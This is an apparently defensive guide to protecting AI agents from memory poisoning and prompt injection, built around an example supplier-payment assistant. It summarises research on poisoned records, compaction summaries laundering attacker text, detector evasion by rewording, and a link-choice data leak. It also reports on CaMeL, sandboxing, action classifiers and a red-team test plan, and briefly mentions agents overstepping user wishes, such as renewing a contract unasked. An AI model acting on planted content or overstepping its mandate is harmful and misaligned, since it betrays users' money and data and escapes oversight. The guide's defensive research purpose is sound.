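Removing the poisoned records turned a corrupted response into a clean one in 95.7% of cases for single records, 88.9% for sets and 92.2% for situational records. But the researchers already knew which records to remove. An investigator who didn't know would need 10 reruns to test ten retrieved records one at a time, 45 to test every pair and 120 to test every group of three. This many reruns is reasonable after an incident but far too slow for screening every answer.

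The same work shows why retrieval needs its own check. Across the defences applied when memory is written, 38.59% of the attacks that used sets of records got into the store and failed only because the agent didn't retrieve every record in the set. When it did retrieve the full set, 83.6% of the attacks succeeded.

### Four steps for the supplier's note

Here is how a fuller procedure would treat the note about the paper supplier's new bank account.

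1. When the assistant saves the note, the harness attaches its provenance: a PDF, from an email sent by an outsider, with the date and the email's identifier.
2. The harness lets the note report what the PDF says. It doesn't let the PDF create a standing instruction, such as a rule to pay that account from now on.
3. When the user asks for the month's payments, the harness retrieves everything it holds on the supplier and checks the records together. The note disagrees with the account on file.
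4. Before the assistant drafts a payment to the new account, the harness asks the user to confirm the change.

Each check makes the agent a little less useful. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) points out that attack success rates don't measure this loss. An agent that refused to use any memory would have a perfect score.

### Keeping provenance with each record

Reading a memory's text is a poor way to decide whether to trust it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* tested four prompt injection defences on memory attacks. The best, PromptArmor, caught 67.67% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless inputs. It caught 84.44% of attacks with obvious signs, such as a command to remember something, but only 42.50% of those that looked like ordinary facts or records of past work. Retraining PIGuard raised its catch rate only from 38.33% to 47.67%, and raised its false alarm rate from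 0.33% to 5.33%.

Rewording an attack can get it past some detectors. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, a version of PromptArmor using a ChatGPT model caught 85% of attacks written as firm instructions, but only 6% after they were reworded as false facts or polite requests.

A memory's origin is even harder to judge from its text after the agent has summarised it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) found that summaries made outside content look like the user's own history. Attacks then succeeded in up to 93.3% of cases, and filtering the prompt made no real difference. A defence that relied on recorded provenance rather than wording allowed no unauthorised actions, whichever of the tested models wrote the memories. Those were fairly small open models, but more persuasive summaries shouldn't defeat a defence that depends on the platform's records.

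The harness, not the model, has to assign the label. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) bases the label on the channel through which the content arrives, such as the user's authenticated input or an approved tool. A note the agent writes gets the label of its least trusted source. Louck used a computer to check every reachable state of a simplified memory system. If the label was not fixed when a record was written, some sequence of steps let an untrusted record authorise a consequential action.

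Storing the labels takes almost no resources, but acting on them can take a lot, because most notes from a day of reading email will have the lowest label. The harness can use provenance to decide how much checking a record needs before the agent relies on it, but provenance can't separate a supplier's true statement from a false one when both arrive by the same route.

### What outside content may add to the store

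*When Agents Remember Too Much* tested rules for saving memories. The researchers sent poisoned emails and calendar invitations to five memory systems, each running on four models. Without a defence, the systems saved the poison about 98% of the time, and it later changed the agent's behaviour about 60% of the time on average.

Their loosest rule asks a model whether a proposed memory would be useful. It did little on most models. A stricter rule has the model score the memory from 0 to 1 on its source *o*, the reliability of its information *r*, its type *t* and its usefulness for future tasks *u*. Ordinary code then calculates

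value = 0.6*u* + 0.4*r*

danger = *t* × (1 − *o*)

and saves the memory if its value is above 0.4 and its danger below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1 and a fact has a score of 0. An untrusted email has a source score of 0.2 and a client's email 0.5.

An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a danger score of 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, and the rule rejects it. The same instruction from a client scores 0.5 and can get through. A false bank account number is scored as a fact, so its danger score is zero whoever sent it. If the model rates the number as essential, its value is at least 0.6, and the assistant saves it. These gaps probably help explain why the rule still let in 70% to 84% of the attacks when Gemini 2.5 Flash did the scoring.

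The strictest rule uses a seven-item checklist. It rejects any memory that seems likely to change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way, and a second model checks for signs that the memory has misled the first model. This cut the share of poisoned memories saved to an average of 15% on three of the models. On the small Llama 3.1 8B, which had trouble with the checklist, the share was 77%.

A simpler rule would bar outside content from creating any instruction, preference or procedure, even if the sender is reputable. A model would still have to decide which type each memory is, but a high score on another check could not override the ban. Procedures that an agent saves from finished tasks need particular care. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* describes agents that revise such a procedure each time it runs without an error, so a step an attacker planted can become more firmly established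 with every run.

Such a ban also slows down honest requests. If a client wrote to say that all future invoices should go to a new address, the user would have to confirm this before the assistant could adopt it. That seems a reasonable burden for changes to payments and contacts, but it would be tiresome for every formatting preference.

### Checking records together on retrieval

*When Agents Remember Too Much* adds a model that screens memories before they return to the context. It drops a memory that is irrelevant to the request, contradicts trusted information, or contains either unverifiable claims from an outside source or an instruction from an untrusted source. With this screen and the strictest rule for saving memories, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on average for three of the models and 20% for Llama. The screen made up for much of Llama's poor performance when writing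 memories.

The researchers measured the defence's effect on ordinary work in a simulated working week of emails, meetings and changed deadlines. For A-Mem, the memory system they examined most closely, the strictest rule or the retrieval screen usually lowered a score for matching the correct answer by 0.01 to 0.04, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell more with Llama because it blocked many genuine memories. The test covered only five days, and an assistant that has worked with someone for a year has more genuine memories that could be blocked. The screen also adds a model call and some delay whenever the agent retrieves memories. None of the attackers in these tests knew about the defence.

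This screen checks retrieved memories one at a time, which isn't ideal for the sets in Gao and colleagues' benchmark. The harness could instead give the checking model all the records at once, with their provenance and the user's request, and ask what action they would lead to if they were true. In the example with the two deployment environments, the answer would be that the agent is about to send the company's software to an address that came only from an outsider.

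Retrieving fewer memories also reduces the risk. HERMES, which loads its saved memories at the start of every session, acted on 64.70% of the poisoned memories it had saved. OpenClaw, which has to call a search tool to retrieve memories, acted on 17.40%. Multiplying the rates for saving and use within each type of attack, then averaging, gives an overall attack success rate of about 43% for HERMES and 5% for OpenClaw. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* argues that HERMES's freer design helps agents with long tasks, but it doesn't measure how much OpenClaw loses without it. A user would notice the loss when OpenClaw failed to search for something it had been told.

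### Approval that a memory can't supply

A memory might contain a claim that the user has already approved the supplier's new account. The harness shouldn't accept that claim as approval, because the attacker could have written it. Under Louck's rule, an untrusted record can lead to a consequential action only if several independent trusted sources support the record or the user gives fresh approval for that action. Two emails from the same supplier wouldn't count as independent, and neither would an email and the agent's summary of it.

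Each question takes the user's time and attention, so the harness should ask only about actions such as paying a new account, sending private files to a new address or deleting records. The harness can also save the user's answer and record the user as its source. If the user phones the supplier and confirms the account, the harness needn't ask again before next month's payment to the same account.

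Refusing every risky action that involves a memory would be safer but much less useful. Xu and colleagues found that such a defence blocked attacks but also rejected legitimate actions, while their provenance-based defence still allowed actions the user had confirmed.

### Summaries that agents write when their context fills

An agent with no memory store can still retain poisoned content through compaction. When its context is nearly full, the harness has a model summarise the earlier work, then drops most of the original and continues from the summary. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) notes that every long session needs compaction. Switching off an agent's memory feature therefore doesn't prevent poisoned content from persisting this way.

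In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex. In every one, the harness inserted the summary as a user message. Some defences, including Progent, infer the agent's permissions from the user's requests. After compaction, they can treat a model-written summary that contains an attacker's text as if the user had typed it.

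In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice came from the attacker and stated a different account number as plain information. The harness then compacted the session into a summary, and the user asked the agent to pay the rent. Permissions based on the summary allowed a payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases with one model writing the permissions and 59% with another. Permissions based on the user's own words never allowed that payment.

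The models that wrote the summaries were good at detecting commands. In a related test, when the attacker's account arrived as part of an injected instruction, they flagged it as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it. They rarely flagged an account that arrived as ordinary data.

Fei and colleagues prove that better reading can't fully solve this. Let *p*(genuine) be the probability that a check accepts a value from a genuine record, and *p*(forged) the probability that it accepts one from an attacker's imitation. For any check that sees only text, with nothing to show who wrote which part,

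*p*(genuine) − *p*(forged) ≤ TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how well the best possible test can distinguish genuine text from forged text. If an attacker's notice looks exactly like a landlord's, TV is zero, and the check will accept the forged notice as often as the genuine one.

With their remedy, the agent still reads the summary, but the permission system receives only the user's messages, complete and in order. The harness marks each message with a cryptographic tag when it arrives. If any are missing or altered, the permission system permits nothing. In 40 attacked sessions, no attack succeeded while the agent worked from the summary.

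The agent completed 19 of the 40 user tasks with this protection and the summary presented as a tool result. It completed 18 with the summary presented the same way but no protection, and 27 without compaction, so most of the loss came from compaction. Checking the tags took less than half a millisecond. The agent ran on an old model, GPT-4o-mini, so the task counts are weak evidence about current products. The protection can't help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives.

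OpenAI made a related change to Codex in October 2026, so that its reviewer for risky actions now treats summaries as the assistant's words. Fei and colleagues tested both versions with summaries they had altered to include a fake user request for a payment. The earlier version approved the payment in 5 of 33 cases and the new version in none.

An attacker can influence when compaction happens and what it keeps. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* explains that a long document can fill the context and trigger compaction while the poison is still there. Attacks that repeated a claim to help it survive the summary got it into lasting memory in 85.17% of tests on HERMES and 45.10% on OpenClaw. An attacker can also try to make a summary leave out a safety rule. In *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026), the model GLM-5.1 never broke a rule because of ordinary compaction, but it broke one in 22%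 of tests after an attacker planted text aimed at the summary.

Summaries can contain errors even without an attacker. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, found false approvals in 0.1% and 1.3% of the summaries written by two small open models, and made-up restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. In one case, a manager approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary kept only the approval. Replacing the false approvals with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although Chu combined those runs after seeing the results.

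OpenAI has seen a model write instructions to itself during training. According to Convective's *AI Agent Memory Poisoning*, the model ignored an obvious jailbreak in its own summary but obeyed an ordinary-looking rule to answer in no more than 30 words and without using tools. A filter for dramatic wording would have flagged the jailbreak but missed the rule the model obeyed.

When the harness compacts a session into a summary, it should treat the summary as a memory and give it the trust label of the least trusted material in it. The summary can record what the agent has done and found, but the harness should reload the rules, the user's requests and any approvals from its own records after each compaction. This takes up some of the space that compaction frees, but the user's messages are usually a small part of a long session.

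### Cleaning up after finding poison

Deleting the poisoned record is only part of the work, because the agent may already have copied it, summarised it or acted on it.

1. Stop the agent from writing memories and taking consequential actions. Save a copy of the store and the logs as evidence.
2. Use the record's provenance to find the email, page or file it came from. If the provenance is missing, search the logs for distinctive names, addresses or numbers, and use removal tests to see which records produce the bad response.
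3. Find everything else that came from that source, including parts of a set that look harmless alone. Block the source, or the agent may read it and save the poison again.
4. Follow the links to everything the agent derived from those records, such as notes, session summaries, saved procedures and messages to other agents. Remove these too, or rebuild them from clean material.
5. List every session that loaded an affected record and review what the agent did in it. For the supplier's note, this means checking payments and drafts, correcting the budget and warning anyone who received the false account number.
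6. Repeat the requests that triggered the harm, along with some ordinary ones, before letting the agent write memories again.

Step 4 is easy to underestimate, because a memory system can copy a poisoned entry into its records of later sessions. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of agents that learn new skills from old ones. Removing the harmful skills recovered little of the agent's lost performance. Removing all the skills descended from them recovered more, but not everything, and the researchers could do this only because they knew the full line of descent.

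A team that hasn't kept such links can restore the whole memory store from a snapshot taken before the attack. This removes poisoned copies that nobody has identified, but it also discards every genuine memory saved since the snapshot, which could be a lot if the attack happened months ago. It may also bring back something a user has asked the company to delete. With regular snapshots and a log of later changes, the team can restore the last clean version and add back the records that came directly from the user.

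Restoring the memory store doesn't undo what the assistant has already done. If the assistant used the false account number in a payment that someone approved, the firm has to contact its bank. If a budget or shared document still contains the number, it can poison the restored memory the next time the assistant reads that file.

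## Limiting what an agent can do after it reads untrusted content

Some poisoned content will get past all screening and memory checks, so a team also has to decide what the agent can do after reading it. David C advises assuming that an attacker can do anything they could do with direct access to the agent's tools. Under that assumption, an attacker could use the supplier assistant to search the whole mailbox, request any web address, change the budget, save notes and draft payments.

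OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) suggests looking for the most serious effect an agent can complete before it needs another independent decision. By this measure, the assistant's web tool is more dangerous than its payment tool, though it looks safer. A person still has to release any payment the assistant drafts, but requesting a web address can send out stolen data immediately, as it did in EchoLeak.

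### Three abilities that are dangerous together

An agent can leak data when it has access to private data, reads content an attacker could have written, and can communicate with the outside world. Willison (2025) named this combination in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, and EchoLeak depended on it. Sometimes a single connector supplies all three parts. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read strangers' bug reports, read private projects and publish proposed changes. Vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the channel that could send data out, but they can't do this for users who assemble the same combination from several companies' tools.

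Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the idea into a design rule, and widens the last item to include changing things as well as sending data. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- **A:** it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

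If a task needs all three, the agent shouldn't work on its own. A person or another reliable check has to supervise it.

The supplier assistant has all three. Removing any one of them makes it safer and less useful.

| Removed | How the assistant changes | What the user loses | What an attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | It reads only mail from approved senders | Mail from new suppliers | Taking over an approved supplier's account |
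| B | It reads each email in a separate session, without the mailbox, budget or notes | Budget updates and comparison with old invoices | A false summary, or misuse of the web tool |
| C | It can't fetch pages, edit the budget or save notes | Most of the automation | A false summary |

Meta also allows partial restrictions. In its example, an email assistant without C can still send messages, but only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The supplier assistant could similarly propose budget changes for the user to accept.

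The rule limits how many properties an agent can have in one session, and Meta treats a fresh context as a new start. For an agent with a memory store, this works only if the new session loads nothing that came from outside content. If the assistant loaded the note about the supplier's new bank account three weeks later, the session would have property A again, even if the assistant read no email that day.

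Meta's original diagram marked the combination of A and C as safe. Willison objected in *New prompt injection papers* (2025) that an agent with no private data can still do harm if it reads an attacker's text and can change things. For example, an agent that maintains a public website could post a scam there. Meta presents the rule as protection against the most serious consequences and says it doesn't cover misinformation in an agent's answer. An assistant that could only read and summarise would still report the false account number, and the user might then send money to that account.

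David C repeats a stricter rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes content from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. A stranger can't edit the firm's budget, so the assistant couldn't either after reading a stranger's email. But this would block the user's request to update the budget from those emails. To allow the update safely, the software has to let the assistant take a number from an email without letting the email's text determine what action it takes.

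### CaMeL: one model plans and another reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, is designed to make that distinction in ordinary code. It builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. A privileged model uses the tools, and a quarantined model without tools reads outside content. The privileged model never sees that content or the quarantined model's answers, but it can refer to the answers by label.

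The CaMeL paper found a gap in this design. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, using an example from the paper. A user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. An attacker who can write in the notes can't add a step to the plan, but they can get the quarantined model to report a different address for Bob. The privileged model then sends the document to that address.

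CaMeL therefore keeps track of where each value came from. For the supplier request, it would work like this.

**1. The planning model writes a program.** It sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, but nothing from the mailbox. It writes in a restricted form of Python, roughly as follows:

```
for email in get_supplier_emails(days=7):
    invoice = ask_reader("Find the supplier and amount", email)
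    update_budget(invoice.supplier, invoice.amount)
    show_user(ask_reader("Summarise this email", email))
```

**2. An interpreter runs the program.** The interpreter is conventional software and makes all the tool calls. When it fetches an email, it attaches tags to it, which CaMeL calls capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes two kinds of tag, one that records a value's sources and one that records who may read it.

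**3. The quarantined model reads each email.** It returns only the fields the program specifies. The planted text may include an instruction to save a note, but the model has no tool for that, and the program contains no such step. The program also doesn't follow links, so nothing opens the page of "current terms".

**4. Each value keeps the tags of its source.** The amount came from the email, so the interpreter gives it the email's tags. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a recipient's address stays marked as untrusted after a model extracts it from an email.

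**5. The interpreter runs a policy before each tool call.** A policy is a small function that allows or denies the call based on the tool, its arguments and their tags. The system can also ask the user to approve a call that the policy doesn't allow automatically.

A reasonable set of policies for the small firm might produce these decisions:

| Proposed call | Source of the important value | Decision |
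|---|---|---|
| Enter an invoice amount in the budget | Supplier's email | Allow, in the amounts column only |
| Show the user a summary | Supplier's email | Allow, because the user may read the email |
| Draft a payment to the account on file | The firm's records | Allow |
| Draft a payment to a new account | Supplier's PDF | Ask the user |
| Email last month's budget to a supplier | The firm's records | Deny, because the supplier may not read it |

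None of these decisions requires the system to recognise an attack. It treats the fourth call the same way whether the PDF is genuine or forged, and however persuasive the text is.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves this kind of guarantee for a small agent with private notes and a public email. The interpreter blocks the agent from sending out any answer based on the notes, so the notes stay private whatever the quarantined model does. The guarantee fails if the attacker can see the arguments of blocked calls, because they may contain the private text. Revealing only the name of the blocked tool is harmless. Teams using such a system should therefore keep arguments out of any error message or log that an outsider could read.

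### Wrong answers that break no rule

*CaMeLoT* notes that an injection reaching the quarantined model can still change the values the model returns. This gives an attacker much less power than control of the tools, but those values can include summaries. If the planted text makes the quarantined model write that the paper supplier has changed banks, the interpreter will show the user that summary. The policy permits this because the user is allowed to read a summary of their own email.

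The same problem affects numbers. An attacker could inflate an invoice amount, and the program would enter it in the correct column. A policy could require amounts to match a purchase order, but a firm can't write a similar rule for every sentence in a summary.

Someone also has to write and update the security policies. Willison calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen, but this requirement makes him nervous because security policies are hard even for specialists. *AutoDojo* (2026) left CaMeL out of one set of tests because CaMeL would have needed extensive policies for each environment.

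A smaller drawback of CaMeL is that its planner has to write code to handle a tool's output before seeing it, while an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several cooperating agents, had to add a description of the output format to every tool in two benchmarks before the agents could complete a reasonable share of tasks. These descriptions only have to be written once for each set of tools.

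### AgentDyn: tasks that can't be planned in advance

On AgentDojo, CaMeL stopped nearly every attack while completing many tasks. But *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan after it starts. An agent can therefore look safe and useful on AgentDojo by sticking to its first plan.

Li and colleagues built 60 tasks that an agent can't finish if it ignores every instruction it finds. Each task includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a note on a checkout page telling the customer to log in first. The tasks involve shopping, managing projects on GitHub and everyday errands, and they take 7.1 steps on average, about twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining the tasks with 28 attacker goals gave 560 attack cases.

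These are some of the results with GPT-4o as the agent:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
| PromptGuard2, a trained classifier | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| PIGuard, a trained classifier | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Tool filter | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
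| DRIFT | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the other three models in the main comparison. Its perfect security score means little, since an agent that took no actions would get the same score. DRIFT did better because it makes a plan first but lets a second component approve changes to it. Even so, it lost almost half of the completed tasks.

Yu and colleagues' agent completed slightly more AgentDojo tasks with a filter than without one. In AgentDyn, however, the tool filter often hid a tool that seemed irrelevant at the start but became necessary later.

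CaMeL's completion score of zero comes from tasks that Li and colleagues designed to defeat fixed plans, so it doesn't predict how CaMeL would handle a weekly budget update. The researchers also told agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, which CaMeL would normally do when a policy blocks a call. The zero on every model may also partly reflect the work needed to adapt CaMeL to each new set of tools. The attack figures are weaker evidence than the completion figures, because the main models were old and the researchers used a single generic attack template.

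Meta-SecAlign, the specially trained Llama model, was the only defence that kept both task completion and attack success at reasonable levels. It completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks succeeded against it, compared with only 1.9% on AgentDojo. Nasr and colleagues found that adaptive attacks succeed far more often than either attack figure suggests.

### Fixed plans and narrow permissions

Most teams won't build a custom interpreter, but they can use parts of the same idea. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describes a paper by 11 researchers that collects such designs, all of which prevent an agent from taking on arbitrary tasks.

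The simplest limit is a fixed plan. The agent chooses its tool calls before it reads any outside content, and the harness refuses any others. This stops a poisoned email from adding a step, but without CaMeL's tags, the email can still change an address or amount in a planned step. A fixed plan suits routine work such as the budget update but fails on tasks like those in AgentDyn.

Narrow permissions limit what each step can do. OpenAI's enterprise guide gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and amount are within its limits, but renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked it to do. Permission to use the payment tool is therefore too broad. The agent should have permission to pay only approved invoices, and a new commitment should need separate approval.

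OpenAI recommends enforcing a limit as close as possible to the thing it protects. If the payment system itself refuses any unapproved payment above €500 and accepts at most two a week, the most an attacker can take in four weeks is

€500 × 2 × 4 = €4,000,

whatever the model reads and however badly it is misled. A screen can make a theft less likely, but it can't put a ceiling on the loss.

Passwords and access keys need limits too. OpenAI advises giving the agent short-lived credentials that work only for the current task, and keeping longer-lived ones out of its context. For coding agents, Willison suggests using keys for test accounts with strict spending limits, so that a thief can do little with a stolen key.

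### Limits on outgoing connections

Willison thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the trifecta's three abilities to remove. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes a check in ChatGPT called Safe Url, which tries to detect when a web request would pass information from the conversation to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way.

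In June 2026 OpenAI released Lockdown Mode, a stricter option that uses fixed rules to restrict outgoing requests. Poisoned content can still make ChatGPT's answers wrong in this mode. Willison welcomed the mode because it doesn't rely on a model to judge whether a request is safe, but he also took its existence as a sign that ChatGPT's normal settings don't reliably stop a determined attacker from stealing data.

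These limits are easy to get slightly wrong, as several incidents in Willison's collection show. Salesforce's agent could load images only from approved domains, but one of those domains had expired, and researchers registered it. Another company's agent could connect only to listed services, but one of those services let anyone open an account, so an attacker could have files uploaded to their own account. In both cases, the company approved a destination without establishing who would receive the data sent there.

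A subtler leak affected Claude's tool for fetching web pages. The tool refused addresses that the model had made up, which prevented it from adding private data to an address. It did follow links on pages it had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and got the model to spell out the user's name by choosing links. Each choice among 26 links reveals up to

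log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits,

so ten page requests are enough for a ten-letter name, though every address was one the rules allowed. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links from the pages it fetched. For the supplier assistant, a similar rule would mean opening only pages that the user has named or the firm has approved.

### Isolation

A team can also run an agent in a container or on a separate machine that holds no private files or credentials. Anything the attacker makes it do then affects only that environment. Jarmak stresses that the damage an agent can do depends on what it can reach, and that a warning in the prompt doesn't remove any of that access. Backups, for instance, help only if the agent can't reach them. In the database incident Jarmak uses as an example, the same failure could reach both the main data and the recovery copies.

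Anthropic describes sandboxing a coding agent as safe but says it takes work to maintain, since someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer weakens the isolation. The supplier assistant can't do all its work in a sealed container because it needs access to the mailbox and the budget. But the harness could open PDFs in a sealed container with no network access and pass back only the extracted fields.

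### Asking the user

When no rule settles whether to allow an action, the system usually asks the user. This is a weak safeguard if it happens often. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the share of permission prompts users approve has risen from 93% to 97%.

A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers. They knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

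The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was promoting an automated alternative. Even so, the decline during a session is hard to explain except by habit. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions begin with permission checks switched off, which suggests that many users have given up on the prompts.

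People do pay attention to some approval requests. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans appear less often and are easier to compare with what the user wanted. For the supplier assistant, one request covering all the week's payments, with the changed account marked, would probably work better than a request for each tool call. OpenAI's guide recommends showing the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service.

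The reviewer's answer also has to determine whether the action goes ahead. Jarmak points out that some review systems record a rejection without blocking the action. A team can check for this by rejecting a test payment and confirming that the payment system never receives it.

### Automated checks on actions

A model can review each proposed action in place of the user. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier compares risky actions with what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the outside content or the agent's explanations, so instructions on a poisoned page can't reach it directly. After the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the agent has to check with the user.

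This classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. The human testers had approved 800 of those, and they blocked only six that the classifier allowed. Using both would have stopped 943 commands, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The classifier does less well on subtle cases. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses, it identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. It also wrongly flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls.

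Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection in July 2026, with 72 scenarios and ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But attacks on Claude succeeded just 0.09% of the time even with auto mode off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence of the value of reviewing actions. Attacks succeeded in 19.03% of attempts when it had full access and 5.83% when OpenAI's automatic review was on.

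Those attacks were developed against an older Claude model, not the ones tested, and Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in both companies' products. Action checks of this kind reduce risk, but they are models and can make mistakes. OpenAI's guide says that advisory checks should never be the only protection against an effect that must not happen automatically.

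### The dispute over what screens are worth

David C, who would rely mainly on fixed limits, advises being wary of any product whose maker says it can stop prompt injection. He suggests that a system that can't tolerate the risk that remains despite those limits may not be a good use for a language model.

Willison's objection is about persistence. Vendors of screens often advertise that they catch 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in security because an attacker will look for the other 5%. If each of 20 different attempts had an independent 5% chance, the probability that at least one would succeed is

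1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The value of a screen depends a lot on whether the attacker can keep trying. Real attempts aren't independent, and an attacker who learns from failures could succeed more often than if they were. But if someone leaves an injection on a public page and moves on, a 95% catch rate removes most of the danger.

OpenAI argues in its article on designing agents that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks people use on each other. An email that refers to last week's meeting and asks for some employee details looks like ordinary work. Identifying it as an attack requires working out whether the sender is lying, often without the necessary background. OpenAI says that screens between an agent and the outside world usually miss fully developed attacks of this kind. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who has a refund limit because some customers will fool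 them. Fortune (2025) reported that the company doesn't expect prompt injection ever to be completely solved.

Anthropic relies more on screening, though it screens actions as well as content. It argues that to succeed, an injection must avoid detection when the agent reads it and then produce an action that a second model, which hasn't seen the injection, classifies as safe and consistent with the request. An imperfect screen is still worth having if users would otherwise approve everything or switch the checks off. People who find sandboxes and detailed permissions too restrictive will stop using them, even though those controls may be safer in theory.

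AgentDyn gives that argument some support, since the strictest designs could do little or none of its open-ended work. Limits on actions also don't address some harms at all. If poisoned content tells the assistant to misrepresent an email, a rule about payments or web requests would never apply, but a screen might remove the instruction before the assistant writes its summary.

Willison replied to Anthropic's results in August 2026. He accepted that auto mode is better than asking people to approve actions all day, but noted that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands and asked for more independent testing. He also doubted that any such check could recognise a malicious software package when a project's instructions present it as a normal part of running the tests, because the command would look like what the user had asked for. He concluded that more effort should go into running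 agents where they have no data or tools that could do serious harm.

The two sides are closer in practice than these arguments suggest. OpenAI says most attacks it sees on ChatGPT fail because the model is trained to refuse, and Safe Url is there for cases where the model is persuaded. Anthropic's classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, including sending code or secrets outside, but Anthropic still recommends that people review important changes to live systems themselves. David C accepts that marking outside content can make attacks harder.

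Opinions differ on whether an agent with private data, outside content and a way to act can run unattended when only models are checking it. For payments and confidential files, the case against this is stronger. A fixed limit still holds when someone invents a new attack, and if it is too strict, the user finds out because the task stops. When a checking model misses an attack, the user gets no warning. For open-ended work on files that a team can restore, a good model with automated checks may be a reasonable choice, because the available fixed limits would prevent much of the work and the possible loss is small.

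The supplier assistant does both kinds of work. The firm can apply a rule that no email can change to every payment to a new account, and it loses little because suppliers seldom change banks. It can't apply a similar rule to the weekly summary, so the main protections there are screening and a user who knows the suppliers.

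## Testing whether the checks hold

A team has to attack its own agent to find out whether its screens, memory rules and limits work together. The test should cover every entry point in the inventory and show where each attack stopped. Published results can help the team choose a model, but they come from tests of other agents against other attacks.

### Running the test

The team needs a copy of the agent with the same model, harness and settings as the real one, but with test accounts and no private data.

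1. For each entry point, write an instruction that is harmless and easy to trace. One in a PDF might ask the assistant to put a particular code in an empty cell of the budget. Each entry point gets its own code, so that the team can tell which route a code took.
2. Plant some false facts too, such as the number of a test bank account. An agent may ignore planted instructions and still believe planted facts, as Choi and colleagues found.
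3. Run ordinary tasks that bring the agent into contact with the planted text, and run each one several times, because a model's output varies.
4. For each run, record whether the text reached the model, whether a screen flagged it, whether the model tried to follow it, and whether the action took effect.
5. If the agent saved anything, open new sessions and check whether it loads the record and acts on it.
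6. Run the same tasks without the planted text.

The records in step 4 should come from the harness's logs and the affected systems, not from the agent's own account.

Suppose the team makes 100 runs at each of four entry points, using a screen that blocks whatever it flags. The results might look like this:

| Entry point | Flagged and blocked | Reached the model | Followed | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
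| Email body | 82 | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Hidden text in a PDF | 0 | 100 | 9 | 0 |
| Linked page | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Saved note | 0 | 40 | 12 | 12 |

PDFs and linked pages have the same result in the last column, but for different reasons. The assistant never opened the linked page, so those runs provide no evidence about its safety, and the team needs a task that requires opening it. The model followed the instructions in the PDF nine times, and a limit on its actions stopped it each time. Those attacks could succeed if someone later relaxed the limit.

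The screen blocked most of the emails, but the model followed 6 of the 18 that got through. An attacker who learned to get past the screen might get the model to comply about a third of the time, rather than the 6% measured across all emails. Saved notes need attention first, because nothing stopped the assistant once it started acting on one.

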